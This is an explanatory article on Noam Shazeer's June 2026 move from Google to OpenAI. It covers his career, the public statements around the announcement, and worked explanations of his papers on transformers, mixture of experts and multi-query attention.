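# Noam Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI in June 2026

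## Noam Shazeer's career up to June 2026

On 17 June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a vice president of engineering at Google and one of the technical leaders of its Gemini AI models, announced that he was leaving to join OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He had returned to Google less than two years earlier, after running his own start-up.

Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In training, the model predicts each next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to give the actual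 next token a higher probability. Later rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Shazeer has called next-word prediction "the best problem in the world". He gave his reasons in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel: the problem is very simple to state, the web supplies trillions of training examples, and a system that solved it well enough could do almost anything.

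Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, develops the Gemini models, which Google uses in products such as Search and Pixel phones. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and became Google's best-known competitor in AI after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was preparing to list its shares on the stock market when Shazeer announced his move, according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026).

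An upcoming stock market listing matters to new hires because technology companies pay senior staff partly in shares or rights to shares. While the company is private, employees can usually sell those shares only when the company or its investors arrange a sale, at a price negotiated with a few buyers. After a listing, they can sell them on an exchange, often after a waiting period of some months. Someone who joins shortly before the listing stands to gain if the market values the shares above their price at the time of the grant, but takes the risk that it will not. Google has traded publicly since 2004, so its employees can sell their shares as soon as they own them outright.

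### Mathematics, Duke and Berkeley

Shazeer went to high school in Swampscott, Massachusetts, and first came to public notice as a teenage mathematician. In July 1994 he competed for the United States in Hong Kong at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *35th IMO 1994*, 385 contestants from 69 countries took part, and the 30 who scored at least 40 points won gold medals. The Olympiad's official team results show that Shazeer and his five teammates all scored 42 out of 42, and the U.S. Department of Education (1995) noted that no team had achieved a perfect score before. The department described Shazeer as a 19-year-old student at Duke University who planned a career in mathematics.

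Shazeer studied mathematics and computer science at Duke from 1994 to 1998 and won prizes in the Putnam competition for undergraduates. He then began graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, but did not stay long. "I guess I've dropped out of grad programs a few times," he told Patel. He saw Google at a job fair in 1999 but did not apply, because everyone he knew used its search engine and he assumed the company was already huge. In 2000 he sent in a résumé on a whim. At the office he noticed a crayon chart on the wall of the daily number of searches, and the curve looked exponential to him.

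Shazeer started at Google at the end of 2000. In an account he gave some 25 years later, partly for laughs, he said he already wanted to work on AI and planned to work at Google for a little while, then live on the money while he did research. He said a friend in graduate school had made a New Year's resolution to live until the year 3000 by inventing AI, which he thought sounded like a good idea. Google assigned each newcomer a mentor, and his was Jeff Dean, an early engineer who is now the company's chief scientist. Dean was also involved in both of the later turns in Shazeer's career at Google.

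### Spelling and advertising, from 2000

Shazeer's first well-known work was the spelling corrector he built for Google's search engine in 2001. Dean told Patel that Shazeer sent a demonstration link to the whole company, and that the corrector handled everything Dean typed to try to break it, including "scrumbled uggs Bundict", which it changed to "scrambled eggs benedict". Such a corrector relies on a language model in the older sense, a set of estimates of how often words occur together, to choose a likely phrase over an unlikely one that looks similar. Shazeer remembered that it all fitted into the memory of one machine. Patent Leaderboard's *Noam M. Shazeer*, which lists 81 patents in his name, suggests that he did much of this early work with others, but the patents titled "Method of spell-checking search queries" have no co-inventor.

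He also worked with Georges Harik, a Google engineer, on how to identify what a page of text is about. Harik and Shazeer (2007), in *Method and apparatus for learning a probabilistic generative model for text*, described a network in which some nodes stand for words and others for clusters of related words, with weighted links between them. An active cluster node activates the nodes it links to with a probability that depends on the weight of the link. The model can also work backwards from the words on a page to the clusters that would best explain them, so it can recognise a page about baseball that never uses the word. They first filed the idea with the patent office in October 2002.

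Inside Google, the system was called Phil, short for Probabilistic Hierarchical Inferential Learner. In his book *In the Plex*, the journalist Steven Levy writes that an engineer named Phil kept receiving emails about the system and unsuccessfully begged Harik to change its name. The blog post *Google targeted Ads* reproduces the passage and treats Phil as part of the origin of Google's advertising technology, since matching an advertisement to a page requires guessing the page's subject.

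It is harder to establish how much of the advertising business was Shazeer's work. Anderson, Buchheit and colleagues (2004) described Google's method of matching advertisements to the content of a page in a patent application filed in February 2003. Its eight inventors include Harik and Dean but not Shazeer. He is a co-inventor on a related patent for content-relevant advertisements, granted in 2011 and listed by Patent Leaderboard. It is safe to conclude that he co-invented a model of text that was useful for advertising, and that other people designed most of the system around it.

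His other early patents concern the ranking of search results and machine learning on very large data sets. He shares several of them with Harik, Simon Tong, Joshua Levenberg and a Jeremy Bem, who has the same name as one of Shazeer's Olympiad teammates. The patent office granted the first of these in 2007. Years can pass between a filing and a grant, so grant dates don't reliably show when he did the work.

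It is also unclear whether Shazeer worked on a better-known Google project of that period, a language model built in 2007 from counts of five-word sequences in two trillion words of text. Patel suggested to Dean and Shazeer that they had trained it together. Dean replied by describing his own work with the machine translation team, which cut the time their system needed to translate a sentence from 12 hours to about a tenth of a second. He did not mention any involvement by Shazeer. Shazeer said he never expected word counts of this sort to amount to artificial intelligence. The first neural networks that did the same job changed his mind about language modelling.

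### The years away, and Google Brain

By his own account, Shazeer has joined Google three times, in 2000, 2012 and 2024. He told Patel that he "left Google for a few years" after his first stint, then went back one day to visit his wife for lunch. They happened to sit next to Dean and the early members of Google Brain, the company's new research team for neural networks. Dean suggested that he think about deep neural nets, and Shazeer rejoined in 2012. Some other accounts have him at Google without a break from 2000 until 2021. Moyo, for instance, wrote that he joined in 2000 and spent more than two decades contributing to the company's technologies.

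Shazeer's version is more reliable because it is first-hand and Dean, who was part of the conversation, confirmed it ("I wooed him back"). The date of the departure is less certain. Some accounts give about 2009, which would fit "a few years", but Shazeer didn't mention a year. If 2009 is right, his three periods at Google add up to 19 or 20 years. The confusion is understandable, since Patel opened the same interview by saying that both guests had been at the company for 25 years or close to it, which in Shazeer's case counts from his first day and includes his time away.

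The team he joined in 2012 was investigating what much larger neural networks could do. In one early experiment, which Dean described to Patel, the researchers used 2,000 computers to train a network on ten million frames from YouTube videos. One of the network's units came to respond to cats' faces, even though none of the frames were labeled. Dean estimated that the network was perhaps 50 times the size of any before it, and he took the result as a reason to keep going.

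*Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (Shazeer and Pelemans, 2014) presented a language model that still relied on the older method of counting word patterns, including patterns that skip over words. On a standard test built from a billion words of text, it matched the best recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time, and combining the two approaches gave the best result then known. The new model's main advantage was that it needed much less computing. Much of Shazeer's later published work also tries to get the same result with less computing.

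"Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by Shazeer and seven co-authors, introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. He recalled in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that he joined the project after hearing colleagues in a hallway propose replacing the recurrent design with attention, in which a model weighs other parts of a text when it processes one part. He also worked on mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a few of a model's many sub-networks, and on LaMDA, Google's model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 he left Google to co-found Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters.

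### Gemini co-lead, 2024 to 2026

Google brought Shazeer back in August 2024 through a deal with Character.AI reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Several other researchers returned with him, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*. Google told staff in a memo that he would be a technical lead on Gemini alongside Dean, who had mentored him in 2000, and Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher, according to The Star's *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models* (2024).

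A co-lead's daily work has to be pieced together, mostly from what Dean and Shazeer told Patel a few months later. Dean described developing a new Gemini model as a process of elimination. Researchers try many ideas on small models, test the successful ones on medium-sized and then larger models, and include those that still work in the recipe for the final training run. He thought that changes to algorithms, model design and training data contributed at least as much to each new generation as bigger and better hardware did.

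Shazeer estimated that a brilliant idea in machine learning has about a 2% chance of working, and complained mildly that everyone wants to test theirs at the largest scale. At that scale a laboratory gets only one run, and then, he said, it puts brilliant people in a room to stare at the results and work out why something succeeded or failed. He also compared getting many researchers to work on one model with getting many machines to do so. These remarks suggest that a large part of the job was deciding which ideas deserved scarce computing time and finding out what had gone wrong in runs too expensive to repeat.

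Another part of his work concerned how the models fit the chips that run them. Google designs its own AI chips, which can do far more arithmetic if they store each number with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. Shazeer said that neither algorithm designers nor chip designers will make that change alone. Algorithm designers see only added risk and annoyance in less precise numbers, so if chip designers ask them what to build, they will ask for precision. Someone has to consider both sides together to see that the extra speed is worth the trouble. He discussed memory in similar terms, estimating that a model can store roughly one fact per parameter, while each token of text that a user supplies may take up between a kilobyte and a megabyte as the model works. He said that a lot of innovation was going into reducing that figure, but did not claim any of it for himself.

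Shazeer has received little public credit for particular parts of Gemini. Google Research's profile of him, *Noam Shazeer*, has a one-sentence description that calls him "currently co-Tech-Lead for Gemini", and the publications under it start with LaMDA, from his previous period at the company. Patel's introduction lists Gemini among the things Shazeer "invented or co-invented", but that is a host's praise for a guest, and hundreds of people work on such a model. His title is beyond doubt, but outsiders can at present only guess which features of Gemini exist because of him.

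On 10 February 2026 the US National Academy of Engineering elected Shazeer as one of 130 new members. The Hertz Foundation's *Two Distinguished Hertz Fellows Elected to National Academy of Engineering* (2026) ranks election among the highest professional honours for an engineer. Four months later he announced his move to OpenAI, where he would research methods of building models, as Chang reported in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (2026).

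## The announcement and what each side said

OpenAI's employees seem to have heard the news slightly before the public. The company told its staff on Wednesday 17 June that Shazeer was joining, according to The Information (2026), a technology news site that published its story at 5:09 p.m. California time that day. 龙 gave the same date for the notice in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, and wrote that Shazeer confirmed the move afterwards on X.

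His post was four sentences long. He wrote that he was "excited to share that I'll be joining OpenAI" and looked forward to working with the team there. He said that moving on had been a difficult decision, that he was "incredibly proud of the amazing team at Google" and what they had built together, and that working with them had been an honour and a pleasure. He did not mention his new role, as 9to5Google pointed out, or give a starting date. Some reporters presented the sentences in a different order. CRN's *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*, for instance, put his pride in the Google team first, which makes the post read more like a farewell than the original, which began with OpenAI.

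Google told the news agency Reuters, "We are grateful for Noam's meaningful contributions to Google over the years" (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). CRN received the same sentence, so it was probably prepared for reporters. In the version that 龙 translated, Google also wished him well. In the sentence it sent to Reuters and CRN, Google did not mention Gemini or say who would take over his share of Gemini's leadership.

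### Wednesday or Thursday

News reports disagree about the date of the post, mainly because of time zones. Dey and Cai wrote that Shazeer made his announcement on Wednesday, 17 June, while the copy of the post in Neowin's article is dated 18 June. Both are right if he posted after 5 p.m. in California and the copy uses UTC, which is seven hours ahead in June. Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), from a Chinese business and technology site, also gave 18 June, as one would expect in Beijing, 15 hours ahead of California. Fortune (2026) put the announcement on Thursday too, although it is an American magazine. The more natural date is 17 June, because Shazeer lives in Palo Alto and both companies have their headquarters nearby.

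If Neowin's copy uses UTC, the two dates put Shazeer's post at most nine minutes before The Information's story appeared. That is very little time to learn about an internal notice and write an article about it, so the site's reporters probably got the news from OpenAI before he posted.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Wednesday night. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, had also posted a welcome by 6:40 a.m. California time on Thursday, when Huxiu published an article quoting both. The public exchange therefore took less than 14 hours. Huxiu took the speed of the replies as a sign that OpenAI had prepared for the announcement, and the earlier notice to staff supports that.

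### "Only took 10 years"

Altman wrote that Shazeer had been high on his list of people he hoped to work with since OpenAI started, CRN reported. "Only took 10 years," he added, and then, "I think it will be worth the wait!" Huxiu's Chinese translation changed that last sentence from a prediction to a statement that the wait was worth it.

Altman was counting the ten years from OpenAI's founding. OpenAI's timeline of its early history dates the company's public announcement to December 2015, ten and a half years before Shazeer's post. Altman did not say that he had offered Shazeer a job at any time before 2026.

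In December 2015 Shazeer was in his second period at Google, a year and a half before the transformer paper. Altman may well have known of him, since Shazeer had already worked at Google for many years and had a reputation there for unusual ability. But much of the work for which OpenAI praised him in 2026 did not exist when Altman's ten years began, and people easily backdate their admiration for someone who later becomes famous. Google was also not the obstacle for the whole decade, because Shazeer ran Character.AI from late 2021 until August 2024, and OpenAI would have had to persuade him to give up his own company.

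No earlier approach to Shazeer seems to be on the public record. Dey and Cai, CRN and Huxiu do not mention one. An obvious place to look is the correspondence of OpenAI's founders, much of which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company, a dispute unrelated to Shazeer. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which are mainly emails between the founders Musk, Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. A message to Shazeer could easily be missing from such a collection, and a conversation over lunch would leave no record, so the lack of a documented approach is only weak evidence that nobody made one.

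The emails do show why Altman might have wanted Google's researchers. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A laboratory with that aim would naturally try to hire from Google. This makes Altman's remark about Shazeer believable, but the emails don't show whether he acted on the wish before 2026.

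### Lead for architecture research

Chen welcomed Shazeer to OpenAI as its lead for architecture research, according to Huxiu's translation of the post. Architecture research concerns the design of a model's layers and the connections between them, rather than the data and methods used to train it.

龙 reported that Shazeer would explore new architectures and continue to develop the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can go into the next model if it works in tests, because the software and chips around it stay much the same. A new architecture would have to outperform a design that the industry has refined for nine years, and might need new software before anyone could try it at full scale. It is unclear how Shazeer will divide his time between the two.

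On paper, the job is narrower than the one he left. As a Gemini co-lead, Shazeer shared technical responsibility for a whole family of models, and 龙 also credited him with leading pre-training, the long first stage of training, for the new generation. Architecture is only one of the things a laboratory has to get right before that stage. But a title is a poor guide to influence in a research organisation, and neither Chen nor Altman said how many people Shazeer would lead or how much computing power they would have. The computing power may matter more than the title, because an architecture group needs to run many experiments if only about 2% of brilliant ideas work, as Shazeer estimated.

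Chen credited Shazeer with three achievements: transformers, mixture of experts and efficient decoding, which lowers the cost of generating text with a trained model. All three suit his new title, since even his best-known contribution to efficient decoding was a change to the design of the attention layers. Chen wrote that this research had laid the technical foundations of modern AI, which is generous but defensible if one remembers that the transformer paper had eight authors. The headlines in 龙 and Huxiu calling Shazeer the "father of the transformer" are harder to defend.

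Chen did not mention Gemini, Shazeer's main work for almost two years. An OpenAI executive had little reason to praise a competing product. The welcome was based on older research that anyone can read, so it contains no new evidence about Shazeer's time as co-lead.

### Shazeer's own remarks on AGI

Chen also said that Shazeer was firmly committed to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and had thought carefully and deeply about how to make steady progress towards it. AGI usually means an AI that can match people at most or all intellectual work. Building it is OpenAI's stated purpose, so this was high praise from the company's research chief.

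Shazeer had sounded less committed to AGI two years earlier. On 2 August 2024, the day news broke of his return to Google, Allie Garfinkle of *Fortune* quoted him as saying that he did not "particularly care about AGI", at least in the sense of "something that can do absolutely everything a person can do". He was speaking as head of Character.AI, whose chatbots did not need to do everything a person can.

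This can be consistent with Chen's description, because Shazeer objected to a very demanding definition of AGI, and OpenAI has long used a looser one. In its 2018 charter, the company defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Someone can want to build such a system without caring whether it can do everything a person can. Shazeer's high hopes for next-word prediction, and his early plan to fund AI research with his earnings from Google, also suggest a long-standing interest in very capable AI.

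Shazeer may also have changed his mind between August 2024 and June 2026, since he spent most of that period helping to lead one of the largest model-building efforts in the world. But Chen was writing a welcome message, and such messages conventionally praise a new colleague's enthusiasm for the company's mission. Shazeer did not mention AGI in his own post. Huxiu went further than Chen and listed prioritizing AGI among Shazeer's central aims, but did not quote him on the subject. Where the accounts differ, Shazeer's own words are better evidence of what he thought at the time, even if they are now somewhat old.

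He has said less about the dangers of AGI. In September 2023 he spoke to Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in Character.AI. Asked whether he was afraid that AGI would destroy the world, he answered, "No. Not yet." He added that "we're going to work on it as the technology improves". He left open the possibility that later systems might pose such a threat, but he did not address the worry of this approach's critics that a dangerous system could arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

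Shazeer has also said that nobody really understands why large language models work. His best guess, in Garfinkle's article, was "divine benevolence", and he compared the field to alchemy, or to chemistry in the Middle Ages. He seems to have meant this mainly as a description of how researchers work, by trying things and keeping what succeeds. It could also be a reason for caution, since it is difficult to guarantee the behaviour of something that nobody understands.

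It is therefore unclear what Chen meant when he praised Shazeer's careful thinking. The Chinese phrase in Huxiu's translation, 稳步推进, means to move something forward steadily. It could refer to safety, but it could equally describe a researcher who tests each change thoroughly before building on it. Shazeer's remarks from 2023 and 2024 fit the second meaning better.

### Start date, pay and reasons

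Neither company gave the terms of the move or a start date, according to The Next Web's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*. Dey and Cai could not establish when he would leave Google. 龙 wrote that he had formally joined OpenAI, but Shazeer used the future tense in his post, which suggests he had not started by 17 June. He may not have had to wait long, because California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from moving to a competitor, although a departing engineer must still keep the former employer's trade secrets confidential.

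Without a figure for Shazeer's pay, other people speculated. A vice president at a company that sells Google's cloud services, who asked not to be named, told CRN that OpenAI "must have a huge bank account" to hire him and several other expensive people in one year. The vice president had no evident knowledge of the contract. The Next Web argued that the attraction of a leading laboratory can outweigh "a nine-figure reason to stay", meaning hundreds of millions of dollars. That might be true, but the announcement isn't evidence for it, because we don't know what Shazeer gave up by leaving Google or what OpenAI offered him. It is quite possible that OpenAI offered more.

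OpenAI's planned stock market listing might not reveal Shazeer's pay. CRN reported that the company filed confidentially for the listing in May. US rules require a company that goes public to disclose what it pays its top executives, but a research lead may not count as one, however large his grant of shares.

Shazeer did not explain why he left. He called the decision difficult, which implies that he saw good grounds for staying, but he did not say what they were or what outweighed them. People who leave prominent jobs usually thank their colleagues publicly whether or not they were happy, and their employers usually thank them in return. He could have written the same four sentences after a serious quarrel with Google or after an offer from OpenAI unrelated to how Google had treated him.

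## What his published papers contributed

The three achievements that Chen credited to Shazeer all appeared in published papers, so outsiders can check them, unlike his work on Gemini. He shared equal credit for the transformer paper with seven co-authors, was the first of seven authors on the mixture-of-experts paper, and wrote the paper on efficient decoding alone. In 2020 he also published, as sole author, a change to the transformer's feed-forward layers that many developers have since adopted.

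### The transformer

Before 2017 the best translation programs were recurrent networks. After reading each word, such a network updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. It can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, which wastes chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Information about the first word can also affect the last only if it survives every update in between. Many of these programs already supplemented the recurrent network with attention, another way to carry information between words. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence and relied on attention alone.

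A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies each vector by three tables of learned parameters to get three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. Roughly speaking, a token's query describes the information that would be useful to it, its key describes the information it can offer, and its value is that information. The whole operation fits on one line:

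Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are matrices of queries, keys and values, with one row for each token. The raised T swaps K's rows and columns, so that QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product is the sum of the products of two vectors' corresponding entries, and a high total means that the query and key fit well. dₖ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying by V gives each token an average of all the values, weighted by how well their keys fit its query.

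Suppose each key has four entries, so dₖ is 4, and a token's query scores 4 against one token and 0 against another. Dividing the scores by √dₖ, which is 2, gives 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and 1/8.39, or about 0.12. The token receives 88% of the first value plus 12% of the second. Without the division, the weights would be about 0.98 and 0.02.

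Dividing the scores by √dₖ matters more as keys get longer. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ, so typical scores grow with the square root of dₖ. With 64 entries, a score of 8 or −8 would be typical. Softmax would then often give nearly all the weight to one token, and small changes to the parameters would barely affect the result, which gives the training algorithm little information about how to adjust them. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had done badly with long keys, but the division adds almost no computation.

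A single attention operation mixes everything into one average. Multi-head attention runs several operations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own parameters, then joins their results end to end and multiplies them by another matrix. The standard model in "Attention Is All You Need" used vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads that each worked with 64, so the eight together took about as much computation as one full-width head. Different heads can learn different tasks. In a trained model, Vaswani and colleagues found two that apparently connected the word "its" to the noun it stood for.

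Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model adds position-dependent sine and cosine values to each token's vector. A feed-forward layer follows the attention layer and transforms each vector separately. It has about twice as many parameters as an attention layer, which made it the natural focus of some of Shazeer's other work.

With this design, chips can process all the words of a training sentence at once, and information can pass between any two words in a single step. When the model learns to predict text, it sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero and keeps it from copying the answer. However, the model has to score every token against every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many scores. This hardly mattered for single sentences, but for very long inputs Vaswani and colleagues suggested restricting attention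 to nearby words, and several recent models do so in part.

"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer mainly on translation, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine's output matches human translations. The large model scored 28.4 from English to German, more than two points above any earlier result, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. A smaller model, trained in 12 hours, scored 27.3, also above every earlier result. For English to French, the abstract and results table give the large model's score as 41.8, but the text gives 41.0. Both figures are above the 40.56 scored by the best earlier single model, but only 41.8 is above the best earlier score from several models combined.

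Shazeer had set that earlier French record five months before with his mixture-of-experts model. The large transformer needed about a fifth as much computation to train for French as that model did. For German, the large transformer needed slightly more than the mixture-of-experts model, but the small transformer did better than it with about a sixth of the computation.

"Attention Is All You Need" credits eight people equally, in random order, and describes their roles in a footnote. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first transformer models. Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the way the model represents position. Along with Vaswani, he "became the other person involved in nearly every detail". Niki Parmar built and tested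 many variants of the model. Llion Jones wrote the initial code and worked on efficient inference and on visualizing what the attention heads did. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote a new software library that greatly improved the results and sped up the research.

The central idea of "Attention Is All You Need" was not Shazeer's, which fits his own account of joining after he overheard colleagues discussing it. The experiments suggest that his three proposals were not equally valuable. Dot-product attention already existed, and his version added only the division by √dₖ. The sine and cosine pattern did no better than learned position vectors. Multi-head attention clearly helped, as a model with a single head scored 0.9 BLEU points below the best setting. Too many heads also hurt, with 32 heads scoring 0.4 points below the best. The paper also describes Shazeer as involved in nearly every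 detail, a contribution that no experiment can measure. His seven co-authors put their names to that description in 2017, before the paper was famous, so it is stronger evidence than anyone's later recollection.

### Mixture of experts

An ordinary network uses every parameter for every token, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model can avoid this by running only some of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. The idea of mixing experts dates from 1991, and in 2013 other researchers applied it to layers inside a deep network, but their models still ran all the experts. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built layers with thousands of experts but ran only a handful for each token.

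Each expert is a small feed-forward network. If x is a token's vector, the layer's output y is

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, G(x)ᵢ is the weight a gating network gives it, and Σᵢ adds up the weighted outputs of all the experts. The gating network gives every expert a score, adds random noise and keeps the k highest scores. It sets the rest to minus infinity before applying softmax, so the other experts get a weight of exactly zero and the program doesn't need to run them. The layer's memory use therefore depends on the total number of experts, while k determines most of the computation.

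One experiment showed that adding experts could improve a model without much more computation. Shazeer and colleagues trained several models in which each expert had about a million parameters and four experts ran for each word. The smallest model had four experts and the largest had 4,096, but they used roughly the same amount of computation. The smallest did about as well as ordinary networks that used as much computation, while the largest had a perplexity 24% lower. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 30 is roughly equivalent to choosing between 30 equally likely words.

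The gating network tended to keep using the same few experts. Experts chosen early got more training, which improved them, so they received even more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the quantity that training minimizes. The first grows when some experts receive a larger total weight than others, and the second when some receive more tokens. Using both penalties cut the busiest expert's load from 17.8 times the average to 1.14 times, and lowered perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6. Either penalty alone gave almost the same perplexity, so the main benefit of using both was to spread work more evenly across the machines.

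Splitting tokens among experts also made the computation less efficient, because chips work best on large batches. If a layer sends each of b tokens to k out of n experts, each expert receives an average of only kb/n tokens. With 4,096 experts and k equal to 4, that is about one token in a thousand. The researchers solved this by pooling the tokens from many machines before sending them to the experts, so that each expert had a reasonably large batch.

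On the billion-word test that Shazeer had used in 2014, the least computationally demanding of their three large models reached a perplexity of 34.1, slightly better than the 34.7 of the best published model after the same number of passes through the data. It used 6% as much computation per word as that model. The most demanding, which used about as much computation as the earlier model, reached 28.0.

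They then trained models on 100 billion words from Google News, with up to 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters, which was very large for January 2017. Results improved up to 65,536 experts, where perplexity was 39% lower than that of an ordinary network using the same amount of computation, but worsened at 131,072. In translation, the mixture of experts beat Google's existing system by 1.34 points into French and 1.12 into German. It had about 30 times as many parameters but used 40% of the computation per step. A single model for 12 language pairs beat its ordinary counterpart on 11. It did worse on English to Korean, which the researchers attributed to repeating a small number of Korean examples too often.

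Shazeer is listed first on this paper, which usually indicates the main contributor. A note describes Azalia Mirhoseini and Krzysztof Maziarz as "equally major contributors", but it is unclear whether that means equal to each other or to Shazeer. The other authors include Dean and Geoffrey Hinton, and Hinton had co-written the 1991 paper that introduced the idea. There is no breakdown of who did what, as there is for the transformer, so one can credit Shazeer with leading the work but not with any particular part of it.

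These experts sat between the layers of a recurrent network, because the transformer did not exist yet. In 2018 Mesh TensorFlow, a software library that Shazeer built with colleagues at Google, brought them into the transformer. He also co-wrote GShard, which used them for translation in 2020. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. In 2017 Shazeer and his co-authors had guessed that this would fail, because the gating network would need to compare at least two experts to learn which was better. One expert was enough because the layer still multiplies the expert's output by the gating weight, so the training algorithm can calculate whether a higher or lower weight would have helped.

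Fedus and colleagues also replaced the two balancing penalties with one:

penalty = α · N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

The penalty is α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the gating network gives it, and α is a small constant, set to 0.01. With four experts and perfectly even use, every f and P is 1/4, so the sum is 1/4 and the penalty is α. If the network sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the sum is 1 and the penalty is 4α. Each expert also has a limited capacity, and tokens that arrive when it is full skip the layer, which usually happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

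A Switch model with 64 experts reached the quality of T5-Base, an ordinary Google transformer that uses the same computation per token, in a seventh of the time. T5-Base may be too easy a comparison, because a laboratory could have spent the extra memory and effort on a bigger ordinary model. But the Switch model was also 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which uses 3.5 times as much computation per token. Sending each token to one expert instead of two gave a much smaller advantage. In the best setting for each, the one-expert version took 63 hours to reach a chosen level of quality and the two-expert version took 69.

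The largest model in "Switch Transformers" had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts, and it learned four times as fast as the largest T5 model, which had 11 billion parameters. It also showed the limits of adding parameters without adding computation. A Switch model with 395 billion parameters, which did about ten times as much computation per token, predicted text about equally well but scored 89.6 on a reading comprehension test, against 87.7 for the larger model. The model that used more computation was sometimes unstable in training, and the researchers said they had not solved the problem.

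William Fedus and Barret Zoph are equal first authors of this paper, and Shazeer is third. They seem to deserve most of the credit for the simplification, particularly because it contradicted Shazeer's earlier guess. His contribution is clearer in the earlier work they built on, including the 2017 design and Mesh TensorFlow, whose 2018 paper lists him first.

### Multi-query attention

A transformer trains quickly because the whole text already exists, so it can process every position at once. When it generates text, it has to produce one token before it can start on the next. To avoid repeating work, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the key-value cache. Each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the chip must fetch the entire cache from memory every time. Chips can do arithmetic up to a hundred times as fast as they can fetch numbers from memory, so they are idle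 for much of this time.

In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) showed that the ratio of memory access to arithmetic during text generation grows in proportion to n/d + 1/b, where n is the length of the text, d is the size of each token's vector and b is the number of texts the chip handles together. A ratio near 1 means the chip is mostly idle. The second term comes from reading the model's parameters, and a company can shrink it by serving many users at once, because they share the same parameters. The first term comes from the cache, and serving more users doesn't reduce it because each user has a separate cache.

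He solved this by having all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, while each head keeps its own queries. This divides the n/d term by the number of heads.

In a model with 80 layers and 64 heads of size 128, ordinary multi-head attention stores a key and a value for every head in each layer, or 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that is 32 KiB per layer and 2.5 MiB for all 80 layers. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the cache takes up 80 GiB. If the heads in each layer share one key and one value per token, the cache shrinks by a factor of 64 to 1.25 GiB. For every new token, memory that delivers 4 TiB per second would need about 20 milliseconds to read the first cache and 0.3 milliseconds to read the second. The space taken up by one user's full cache could also hold the smaller caches of 64 users.

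Shazeer tested the idea on a translation model with 211 million parameters and eight heads. The time to write each token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. With beam search, a slower method that tracks several candidate translations at once, it fell from 203 to 32 microseconds. Training time barely changed, as expected if the cache is a problem only during writing.

The loss of quality was small. On the main test, the BLEU score fell from 27.7 to 27.5 without beam search and rose from 28.4 to 28.5 with it. In a separate pair of models that predicted ordinary text, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 30.2. Simpler ways to shrink the cache, such as using fewer or smaller heads, gave perplexities of 30.9 or more. In each case Shazeer enlarged the feed-forward layers to replace the parameters the change removed, so the models compared were of equal size. He gave one result per model, and a difference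 of 0.2 BLEU could be chance. More seriously, the models were small and the translations were only 128 tokens long, so we can't tell from his measurements how much quality a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would lose.

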